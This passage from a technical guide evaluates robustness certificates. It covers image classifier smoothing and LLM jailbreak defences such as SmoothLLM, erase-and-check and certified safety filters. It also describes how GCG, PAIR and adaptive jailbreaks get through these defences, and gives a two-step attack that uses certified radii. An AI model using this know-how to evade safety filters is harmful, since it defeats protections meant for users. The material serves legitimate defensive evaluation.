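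| Margin of error | One class chosen in advance | Each of 10 classes | Each of 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 96 | 197 | 411 |
| 5 points | 384 | 788 | 1,645 |
| 3 points | 1,067 | 2,189 | 4,570 |

Comparing two groups takes more images than measuring one. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 10 points, an audit needs about 390 images from each group. For a difference of 5 points, it needs about 1,570 from each.

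Results on the commonly used set of 500 ImageNet photographs can't be broken down by individual class, because at least half of the 1,000 classes have no photograph in it. The full validation set has 50 photographs per class, which gives a margin of error of about 14 percentage points for a class chosen in advance. Certifying all 50,000 photographs with 10,000 noisy copies each would take five days on one graphics processor, at the 8.65 seconds per image that Voráček and Hein measured.

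Splitting a test set by several attributes leaves few images in each subgroup. The 4,742 UTKFace test images cover five racial categories, two genders and five age groups, which makes 50 combinations with an average of 95 images each. The smaller combinations have a margin of error well above 10 percentage points.

A buyer with a limited budget can first certify about 50 images per class, then certify several hundred new images from each of the lowest-scoring classes. The images must be new because a class that scores lowest in a small sample probably did so partly by chance, so its first score is likely to be too low.

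## Check what a language model certificate assumes about the attack

Researchers have also applied smoothing to language models, where the usual attack is a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get a harmful answer that the model would normally refuse. Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, proposed this procedure:

1. Make several copies of the prompt, typically 20 or fewer, and randomly change a fixed share of the characters in each, such as 5% or 10%.
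2. Run the language model on every copy.
3. Use an automatic judge to mark each response as harmful or safe.
4. Take a majority vote over the judge's verdicts, and return one of the responses that agrees with the majority.

The method exploits a weakness of one common kind of attack, which appends a computer-generated string of characters to a harmful request. In the 2023 tests, strings from a program called GCG succeeded against the open model Vicuna 98% of the time without the defence and, at suitable settings, less than 1% with it.

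### An assumption in place of a radius

The Gaussian theorem limits only the length of the change and assumes nothing about the network or the attacker's method. The SmoothLLM guarantee assumes that the attack string is k-unstable, meaning the attack works if fewer than k of its characters are changed and fails if k or more are. It does not limit the length of the attacker's change.

Under this assumption, each copy has some probability s of getting a safe response. (The paper calls this number alpha, but it is unrelated to the failure probability of an image certificate.) With n copies, the probability that the majority is safe is

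P(safe majority) = Σ C(n, t) sᵗ (1 − s)ⁿ⁻ᵗ, summed from t = n/2 (rounded up) to t = n.

With 11 copies, the majority is safe about 98.8% of the time if s is 0.8, but only 75% of the time if s is 0.6. If s is 0.4, the majority is safe 25% of the time, and adding copies lowers that further, to about 2% with 101 copies. The rest of the formula is arithmetic, so the guarantee depends on having the right value of s.

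Robey and colleagues derive s from k by working out how many of the random changes land in the attack string. Their printed formula has a wrong binomial coefficient, which a 2025 revision corrects. Suppose a prompt has 240 characters, 100 of them in the attack string, and the program changes 24 characters in each copy. On average, 10 changes land in the attack string. The table shows the results for 11 copies, ignoring the small chance that a random replacement is the same as the original character.

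| Changes needed to break the attack (k) | Probability that one copy is safe (s) | Probability of a safe majority |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 98% | over 99.9% |
| 8 | 86% | 99.8% |
| 10 | 58% | 71% |
| 12 | 25% | 4% |

The defence almost always works if k, the number of changes needed to break the attack, is 8, and almost always fails if k is 12. Nobody can measure k for an attack that doesn't exist yet, and an attacker who knows about the defence has a reason to look for strings with a high k.

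Taken literally, the assumption is also very unlikely to hold. It requires every string of the same length that differs from the attack string in k or more places to fail, so a single such string that works for the same request would refute it. The calculation needs only the weaker condition that random changes usually break the attack.

The meaning of "safe" depends on the judge. In the GCG tests, the judge checked for typical refusal phrases and counted any response without one as harmful, including replies saying the prompt made no sense. A judge that instead counted harmful answers as safe would make s look too high.

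The guarantee also covers only responses to the altered copies. To improve answer quality, Robey and colleagues tried a variant that returns the model's response to the original prompt when the vote is safe. The formula does not apply to that response, because it answers the prompt as the attacker designed it.

### The revision of November 2025

In *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025) tested the assumption on two open models, Llama 2 and Vicuna, each with seven billion parameters. They attacked with 500 harmful requests, using GCG and PAIR, which uses a language model to reword a request. The attacks succeeded less often as more characters changed, but the success rate levelled off above zero.

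For GCG on Llama 2, they fitted these curves, where k is the number of changed characters:

- Characters changed at scattered places: success rate ≈ 0.292 e^(−0.376k) + 0.013
- A continuous block of characters changed: success rate ≈ 0.165 e^(−0.112k) + 0.043

At k = 6, the first curve gives 4.4% and the second 12.7%. The rates never fall below 1.3% and 4.3%, respectively, no matter how large k is.

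The revised assumption therefore allows a residual success rate, ε. An attack string is (k, ε)-unstable if a copy with at least k changed characters in the string still produces a harmful response with probability at most ε. This gives the bound

s ≥ (1 − ε) × P(at least k of the random changes land in the attack string).

The bound assumes the attack always succeeds on copies with fewer than k such changes. Kumarappan and Mehrotra also give a higher bound that uses the fitted curve for those copies, so its guarantee depends even more on the measurements.

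In the paper's worked example, an organisation wants the defence to succeed against at least 95% of GCG-style attacks on Llama 2 and accepts an ε of 5%. The curve for scattered changes falls below 5% at k = 6. With the 240-character prompt described above, at least six changes land in the attack string 97.8% of the time, so s is at least 0.95 × 0.978, or about 0.93. The paper recommends ten copies, which by its formula would fail on about 2 attacks in 100,000. By the same formula, two copies would already succeed 99.5% of the time, since a tie counts as safe.

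Those figures are far too optimistic if some attack prompts survive changes much better than others. The definition applies to one attack string at a time, but the fitted curve is an average over many. Suppose 5% of attack prompts survive every change and the other 95% always fail. The average success rate is still 5%, but the defence now fails on 5% of attacks however many copies it uses, because voting corrects only errors that vary from copy to copy. A supplier should therefore report the success rate for each attack prompt separately.

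The choice of random change matters too. For block changes, the fitted curve doesn't fall below 5% until k reaches 28. The program in the worked case changes only 24 characters, so the organisation could not meet its own ε with block changes.

### Whether the fit holds for new attacks

A curve fitted to known attacks gives no guarantee against a new one. If a supplier tried 500 attack prompts and none succeeded, it could say with 95% confidence that the success rate is below 0.6%. That bound applies only to further prompts drawn from the same source, and an attacker can use a different source.

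Existing results show that the protection depends heavily on which attack produced the prompts. In Robey and colleagues' comparison of defences, SmoothLLM with ten copies reduced GCG's success rate to 1% or less on all four models tested. PAIR's success rate fell from 82% to 47% on Vicuna and from 50% to 25% on GPT-4. PAIR's prompts depend on their meaning, which usually survives a few misspellings. Kumarappan and Mehrotra likewise found that PAIR's success rate generally fell more slowly than GCG's and levelled off higher. They state that their fitted numbers are specific to each combination of model and attack, and that their analysis excludes attackers who adapt to the defence.

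Robey and colleagues did try an adaptive attack, which targeted a simplified version of SmoothLLM, and it was no stronger than the ordinary one. A later attack did much better. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, attacked the complete defended system on three open models, using 50 harmful requests. The models refused only 62% to 68% of the time with SmoothLLM. (The judge again looked for refusal phrases, so some of the apparent successes may be confused replies.)

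Chen and colleagues argue that even these figures overstate the true robustness, because random changes can hide working prompts from the attacker's search. (Small votes on images misled attacks in the same way.)

### Certificates for a bounded number of edits

Some text certificates limit the number of edits an attack can make and assume nothing else about how it behaves, much as an image certificate limits the size of a change. *RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) smooths a classifier by deleting each element of its input with probability p and taking a vote over many shortened copies. An element can be a byte, a word or a token (a word or part of a word).

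Suppose an attacker inserts, deletes or replaces r elements. With probability p^r, the random deletions remove every trace of the edits, and the classifier then sees the same copies it would have seen without the attack. The edits can therefore reduce the winning label's share of the vote by at most 1 − p^r. The label is certain to win as long as

(share before the edits) − (1 − p^r) > 1/2.

If the lower bound is 0.989, as it was for the cat photograph, the certificate covers 6 edits when p is 0.9 and 66 when p is 0.99. It holds against an attacker who knows the whole system and has unlimited computing power. As with image certificates, the only chance of failure comes from estimating the vote.

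The drawback is that the classifier has to work on what is left after deletion. *RS-Del* reports 91% certified accuracy against 128 edited bytes for a malware detector. With a threshold of one half, the formula allows that radius only if p is at least 0.9946, so the detector receives about one byte in 185. A program file may have enough bytes for this, but a 20-word sentence would usually lose every word.

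*AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) therefore lets the deletion rate depend on the length of the text, and proves bounds that account for the rate changing when an attacker lengthens or shortens the text. It reports that the median number of texts covered by a certificate rose by up to 30 orders of magnitude. For a 200-token text and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, that corresponds to only four or five more edits, because each additional edit multiplies the number of possible texts by several million.

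Both methods certify classifiers. They could protect a filter that decides whether a prompt is harmful, but they don't limit what the language model writes once the filter lets a prompt through.

### Certified safety filters

Chen and colleagues certified filters of this kind, using language models instructed to detect harmful prompts. They replaced random tokens instead of deleting them, and their certificate covers only attacks that replace tokens. For random masking, the bound has the same form as for deletion, with p as the probability of masking a token.

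They masked or replaced each token with probability 0.1. An edited token therefore stays unchanged in 90% of the noisy copies, on average, so a majority vote could not be certified against even one edit. They got positive radii by setting a very low threshold, flagging a prompt as harmful if more than about 46 in a million noisy copies looked harmful. With random replacement, the filter based on GPT-4o had an average radius of 2.02 tokens. With character changes like SmoothLLM's, the average radii ranged from 2.25 to 3.84 characters, depending on the model. When Chen and colleagues recalculated some of the token results with a threshold of 0.1 or 0.5, the average radius fell to zero.

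A buyer should therefore ask for the threshold along with the radius, and for the filter's false alarm rate on ordinary prompts. Chen and colleagues chose their threshold using a set of harmless prompts, but did not measure the false alarm rate independently. Running such a filter also takes a lot of computation. If 46 in a million copies of a prompt look harmful, the filter needs to check about 100,000 copies to have a 99% chance of finding at least one.

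A radius of two tokens is small compared with the 20 tokens that GCG-style attacks often append, and a radius that counts replacements does not cover appended tokens. But a much larger radius would not make sense for short requests. Chen and colleagues estimate that the requests they tested remain harmful under any change of up to about two tokens on average. With a larger radius, a certified filter would also have to flag requests that a few well-chosen replacements had made harmless.

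### Erasing the added tokens

Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, cover longer additions without any vote. Their procedure, erase-and-check, works as follows for text added at the end of a prompt:

1. Run a safety filter on the whole prompt.
2. Erase the last token and run the filter again, then the last two, and so on up to a limit d.
3. Reject the prompt if the filter flags any of these versions.

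If an attacker appends at most d tokens to a harmful request, one of the versions is the original request. If the filter flags that request, the procedure always rejects the prompt, whatever the added tokens are.

The same reasoning works for tokens added elsewhere, but the number of versions the filter must check grows quickly. The table shows this number for a 20-token prompt that may contain up to six added tokens.

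| Where the attacker may add tokens | Versions to check |
|---|---|
| At the end | 7 |
| In one block anywhere | 106 |
| At any separate places | 60,460 |

In the tests, allowing for six tokens at separate places took an average of 28 seconds per prompt, even with a small, fast filter.

The certified detection rate is the filter's accuracy on unaltered harmful requests. It was 92% on 520 requests with Llama 2 as the filter, and 100% on 120 requests with a smaller model trained for the task. A perfect score on 120 requests is compatible with a true rate as low as 97.5%. With up to 20 tokens erased from the end, the procedure accepted 97% of safe prompts with Llama 2 and 98% with the smaller model.

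These rates may not carry over to other requests. The requests came from AdvBench, a standard collection of harmful prompts, and Robey and colleagues point out that 24 of its 520 prompts are requests for almost exactly the same thing. The guarantee also covers only added tokens. When an attacker rewords a request, the procedure is certain to reject the new version only if the filter classifies the new wording as harmful.

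## Decide what the certificate may be used for

A certificate can pass all the earlier checks and still not support its intended use. Comparing two models requires the least additional evidence. Accepting individual inputs at run time, meeting a legal or contractual requirement, and arguing that a system is safe all require more.

### Comparing two models

In a fair comparison, both suppliers certify the same images with the same norm, sample count and alpha, and the buyer compares the results at the radius the application needs. The comparison shows which model has the better guarantee, but not which is harder to attack, because each radius is only a lower limit on the distance to the nearest image with a different label, and one model's limit may be much further below its true distance than the other's.

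Suppose model A has a certified radius of 0.5 on a photograph, and the smallest change an attack finds that alters the label measures 0.6. For model B, the figures are 0.3 and 1.0. The nearest label change is between 0.5 and 0.6 away for A and between 0.3 and 1.0 away for B, so B may well be more robust despite its smaller certified radius. A supplier who claims that a model is more robust, and not just that it has a better guarantee, needs attack results as well.

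The buyer should also compare how much computation and memory each kind of certificate needs. Cullen and colleagues complain that papers rarely make this comparison. A yearly competition, VNN-COMP, tests deterministic tools with shared code and hardware, but it leaves out smoothing. Smoothing needs thousands of network runs, which can be split among many machines, while methods that calculate bounds layer by layer need few runs but a lot of memory. Which is cheaper to run depends on the buyer's equipment.

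### Accepting or rejecting single inputs

A system that relies on certificates at run time has to certify each incoming image. It also needs a fallback for rejected images, an alpha chosen for the number of images an attacker can submit, and separate evidence that its labels are right, since an altered image can also receive a certificate. Cullen and colleagues suggest also using the radius to rank inputs by risk, or showing it to a human operator along with other warning signs.

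The supplier must then decide who gets to see the radius, because it is useful to attackers. *Et Tu Certifications*, which the same research group first posted in 2023, describes an attack that uses certificates in two stages:

1. Start at the original image and move in the direction that most quickly narrows the gap between the top two vote shares. Make each step longer than the certified radius, because no label change can lie closer than that. Stay outside the certified balls of all earlier points as well.
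2. Once the label changes, use the certificate for the wrong label. Move back towards the original by slightly less than the new radius, which cannot restore the right label, and repeat.

For the cat photograph, the first step would be longer than 1.145. Suppose the search reaches a "dog" image that is 1.6 from the photograph and whose certified radius is 0.3. The attacker can move back towards the photograph, to a distance of about 1.3, and know that the label is still "dog".

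The group tested the attack on smoothed networks with alpha at 0.005. The table compares the attack with PGD (projected gradient descent), a standard attack that also takes repeated small steps but does not use the radii. The medians include only successful attacks.

| Dataset and sigma | Success, new attack | Success, PGD | Median change, new attack | Median change, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.5 | 90% | 91% | 2.02 | 2.17 |
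| MNIST, 1.0 | 97% | 99% | 2.23 | 2.62 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.5 | 91% | 92% | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| CIFAR-10, 1.0 | 96% | 99% | 1.26 | 1.46 |
| ImageNet, 0.5 | 63% | 82% | 1.14 | 2.05 |
| ImageNet, 1.0 | 52% | 91% | 1.43 | 3.42 |

According to the abstract, the attack finds smaller changes 74% more often than comparable attacks and reduces the median size of the change by more than 10%. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, where it and PGD succeed about equally often, the reduction is between 7% and 15%. The much larger reductions on ImageNet are less reliable, because the new attack failed on many images where PGD succeeded, and those images probably needed larger changes.

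The paper also reports how often the new attack made the smallest change of all the attacks tried, from 63% to 97% of the time. The ImageNet figures look too high. At sigma 0.5, the new attack fooled 63% of images and PGD fooled 82%. The new attack can therefore have made the smallest change on at most 77% of the images that any attack fooled, but the paper reports 84%. The paper must have left out some of the new attack's failures.

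None of this invalidates a certificate. On CIFAR-10 at sigma 0.5, the median successful change was 56% larger than the certified radius. A buyer can also use the attack to get the upper limits needed to compare two models.

### Who should see the radii

*Et Tu Certifications* recommends treating radii and vote shares as highly confidential and releasing only the label. Hiding only the radius would achieve little, because anyone who knows the vote shares and sigma can calculate it. Keeping sigma secret is not enough either, since the paper's attack still beat the other attacks when it used an estimate of sigma.

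The experiments do not measure how much secrecy helps. The attacker in them could already see the vote shares, so the results show how much using the radii helps an attacker, not how much receiving them from the supplier does. An attacker with a copy of the network can compute every radius without the supplier's help. Secrecy can slow down only attackers who have to query the supplier's system, and the paper leaves measuring that effect to future work.

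Returning only a label or an abstention to the public still has little downside. A system that rejects images below a minimum radius also reveals whether each image passes, so it should limit repeated submissions. Buyers and auditors need more, including the file of vote counts for each test image. That file would help an attacker less than live radii would, because an attacker needs a new radius after every step and the file has one only for the starting image. Certified accuracy curves for a whole test set are safe to publish.

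### Meeting a legal requirement

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life (reprinted in a non-binding guide by the Spanish AI supervisor, AESIA, 2025). Paragraph 4 covers errors, faults and inconsistencies. A smoothing certificate is mainly relevant to paragraph 5, which covers attacks and calls for measures against adversarial examples "where appropriate". The article does not specify a norm, a radius or a pass mark.

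These duties do not apply yet. According to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed many of them. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for the systems listed in Annex III of the Act, which include those used in employment and education. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, from the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

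Suppliers can show compliance by following harmonised standards, which are European standards that the Commission has cited in the EU's Official Journal. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists robustness and cybersecurity among the standards it has requested, but neither is ready:

- **Robustness.** The German standards body began work in May 2025 on a joint standard for accuracy and robustness, according to DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*. The plan has since changed, and DIN now lists robustness as a separate part, EN 18229-5, which began as a project only on 4 August 2026.
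- **Cybersecurity.** The draft covers measures against adversarial examples, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282*. Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, lists it among the standards still under development.
- **Quality management.** This standard, EN 18286, is finished. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks such rules, gives 14 October 2026 as the date it became applicable as a harmonised standard. It concerns how a supplier organises its work.

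In 2022, Voráček and Hein expected the AI Act to lead certification agencies to evaluate certified robustness. As of late 2026, no regulator or published standard is known to accept a smoothing certificate as proof of compliance. AESIA's chapter on formal methods describes equation solvers and layer-by-layer bounds but does not mention smoothing.

A draft international standard on statistical tests for neural networks (ISO/IEC, 2025) does not mention smoothing. It contrasts formal methods, which can give guarantees, with statistical methods, which estimate the chance of a failure and which it calls "not sound". Smoothing falls between the two because it combines a proven theorem with a statistical estimate of p_A. A supplier who wants an assessor to accept a smoothing certificate will have to explain this combination.

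The word "certification" can also mislead. In its section on certifying a model's robustness, AESIA suggests considering licences that restrict harmful uses and a seal from an ethics foundation, neither of which involves a radius. A supplier with smoothing certificates should not call the product "certified" in a document about legal compliance, because readers may think an official body has approved it.

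NIST guidance does not set a pass mark either. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's taxonomy of attacks, is meant to give other standards and future practice guides a common language. Cullen and colleagues write that NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and the information security standard ISO/IEC 27001 both treat risk as something an organisation must monitor continuously and from several sides. A certificate can be one record in that monitoring.

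Lawyers and researchers consider the European rules too vague. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) try to connect the law's terms to those of machine learning. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) argues that robustness always depends on which aspect of performance should stay stable and against which changes, and that the planned standards lack this detail. A supplier can provide it by naming the threat model and explaining why it fits the product.

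### Meeting a contractual requirement

A contract can be more exact than the law. If a buyer requires certified accuracy of at least 50% at an L2 radius of 0.5, the contract should also say who chooses the test images and how much evidence is enough. Suppose the buyer picks 1,000 images at random. Getting 500 correct certificates would be weak evidence, since a classifier slightly below the requirement would get at least that many nearly half the time. To show with 95% confidence that its true certified accuracy is above 50%, the classifier needs at least 527 (leaving aside CERTIFY's own small failure rate).

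Such a contract could adopt several rules from the ISO/IEC draft. The organisation must set its thresholds before the assessment and justify them. During operation, it must regularly collect fresh data and retest the network, more often if the risk is high. The draft also recommends, but does not require, checking the effect of any change in arithmetic when the network moves to new hardware. The buyer should keep the test images secret to rule out certificates faked through rounding.

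### Arguing that a system is safe

An argument for safety has to connect the certificate to actual harm. For a car that must stop at stop signs, it might have these steps:

1. Tampering changes the camera image by less than R.
2. g gives the changed image the same label as the original.
3. g labels the original correctly.
4. The program in the car returns g's label.
5. The car behaves safely when it gets the label, and also when the program abstains.

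The certificate proves only step 2. Step 1 would usually fail for stickers, because turning a single pixel from black to white already changes the image by 1.73. Step 3 is also uncertain. Zargarbashi and colleagues tested a denoiser and transformer that certified 68% of ImageNet photographs to radius 0.5, but a quarter of those certificates were for wrong labels. About half of the photographs therefore had no correct certificate, and the supplier would need a different argument for them.

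AESIA points out that a local guarantee covers only inputs near the one tested. It recommends also checking global properties, which hold for every input in a defined range. Smoothing certificates are local, so a supplier who certifies a test set cannot claim on that basis that each new image is safe.

### Do certificates improve security?

Cullen and colleagues argue that today's certified guarantees may provide "more security theater than actual security", partly because of the gaps covered earlier, such as attacks measured in another norm. They also argue that an ordinary defence should make an attack harder, whereas a certificate measures a distance and may help an attacker who sees it.

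Their remaining argument is about the complacency mentioned earlier, which they think could also discourage further work on the model. They compare this to differential privacy, a way to publish statistics while provably limiting what those statistics reveal about any one person. Researchers in that field have warned that privacy guarantees can become advertising material.

Cullen and colleagues address two replies. The first is that even a partial guarantee improves security. They accept this but object to presenting certificates as definitive proof. The second is that the methods are still for technical users, and ease of use can come later. They answer that non-technical managers will also read the claims and may overestimate them.

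A stronger argument for certificates, which Cullen and colleagues also set out, is that a certificate covers every attack method within its ball, while an ordinary defence may fail against the next one. Researchers trained networks to resist single-step attacks, others then beat that defence with multi-step attacks, and a later defence against those also failed. Smoothing can provide certificates for almost any network, with changes only before the first layer and after the last.

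The proponents are right about what the proof achieves, and the 2025 paper does not contradict them. The prediction about complacency is plausible but untested. Cullen and colleagues present no evidence on how buyers of certified classifiers behave, and the user studies they cite concern privacy. Their criticism therefore applies more to how suppliers describe certificates than to the certificates themselves.

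However, the first reply leaves out the accuracy that is lost in exchange for the partial guarantee. Raising sigma from 0.25 to 1.0 reduced the accuracy of the 2019 ImageNet classifiers on unaltered photographs from 67% to 44%. That loss is worthwhile only if attacks inside the ball are a real threat to the system. A buyer considering dropping another safeguard because of the certificate should list the attacks that safeguard stops and check that they all fall inside the ball.

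### A model statement and an overclaim

Much of the danger that Cullen and colleagues describe comes from wording, which a supplier can correct. The following statement uses invented figures for a classifier with ten classes:

> Version 3.2 of the classifier labels each photograph (224 by 224 pixels) by a vote over 1,000 fresh copies with Gaussian noise (sigma 0.5). If the vote is too close, it returns no label and sends the photograph to a human reviewer, which keeps the chance of returning a label other than the one that would win over all possible noise below 0.001. The supplier certified 4,000 photographs that the buyer had picked at random from its own site, 400 from each class, using one run per photograph with 100,000 noisy copies and a failure probability of at most 0.001. At an L2 radius of 0.5, equivalent to a change of 0.33 levels in every pixel value, 62% of the photographs had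 a certificate for the right label and 8% had one for a wrong label. Another 25% got a label with a shorter radius, and 5% got no label. The share with a correct certificate ranged from 41% for cats to 83% for cars. The margin of error is 1.5 points overall and 7 points for each class. If a photograph has a certificate to 0.5, no shorter change alters the label that wins over all possible noise, and for changes shorter than 0.37 the deployed program returns that label at least 99.9% of the time. The program does not certify new photographs, so none of them has an individual guarantee. The certificates do not show that a label is right. They do not cover longer changes, which include most shifts, rotations and recompression, and even some brightening too slight to see. They also do not cover altered training data, or any other version, noise level or numerical precision. The test included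 no photographs taken in fog or at night.

An overclaim for the same product might read:

> Our AI is certified 99.9% robust against adversarial attacks, with an average guaranteed radius of 0.8, and meets the robustness requirements of the EU AI Act.

The table compares the two.

| Words in the overclaim | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|
| "Our AI is certified" | The supplier certified individual test photographs, for one version of the network at one noise level. |
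| "99.9%" | This is 1 minus alpha, which limits errors in the certification procedure. Only 62% of photographs had a correct certificate at radius 0.5, and only 41% of cats. |
| "robust against adversarial attacks" | The guarantee covers L2 changes shorter than the radius. It excludes many changes that nobody would notice. |
| "average guaranteed radius of 0.8" | The average does not show how many photographs reach the radius the buyer needs, and no single photograph has a guarantee of 0.8 because of it. |
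| "meets the robustness requirements of the EU AI Act" | Article 15 sets no radius, and the harmonised standard on robustness does not exist yet. |

The model statement should also include a date. AESIA recommends updating robustness documents after every relevant change to the model, every retraining and every change in where or how the system operates. A new version of the network requires new smoothing certificates, or shorter radii calculated as described earlier for quantized networks.
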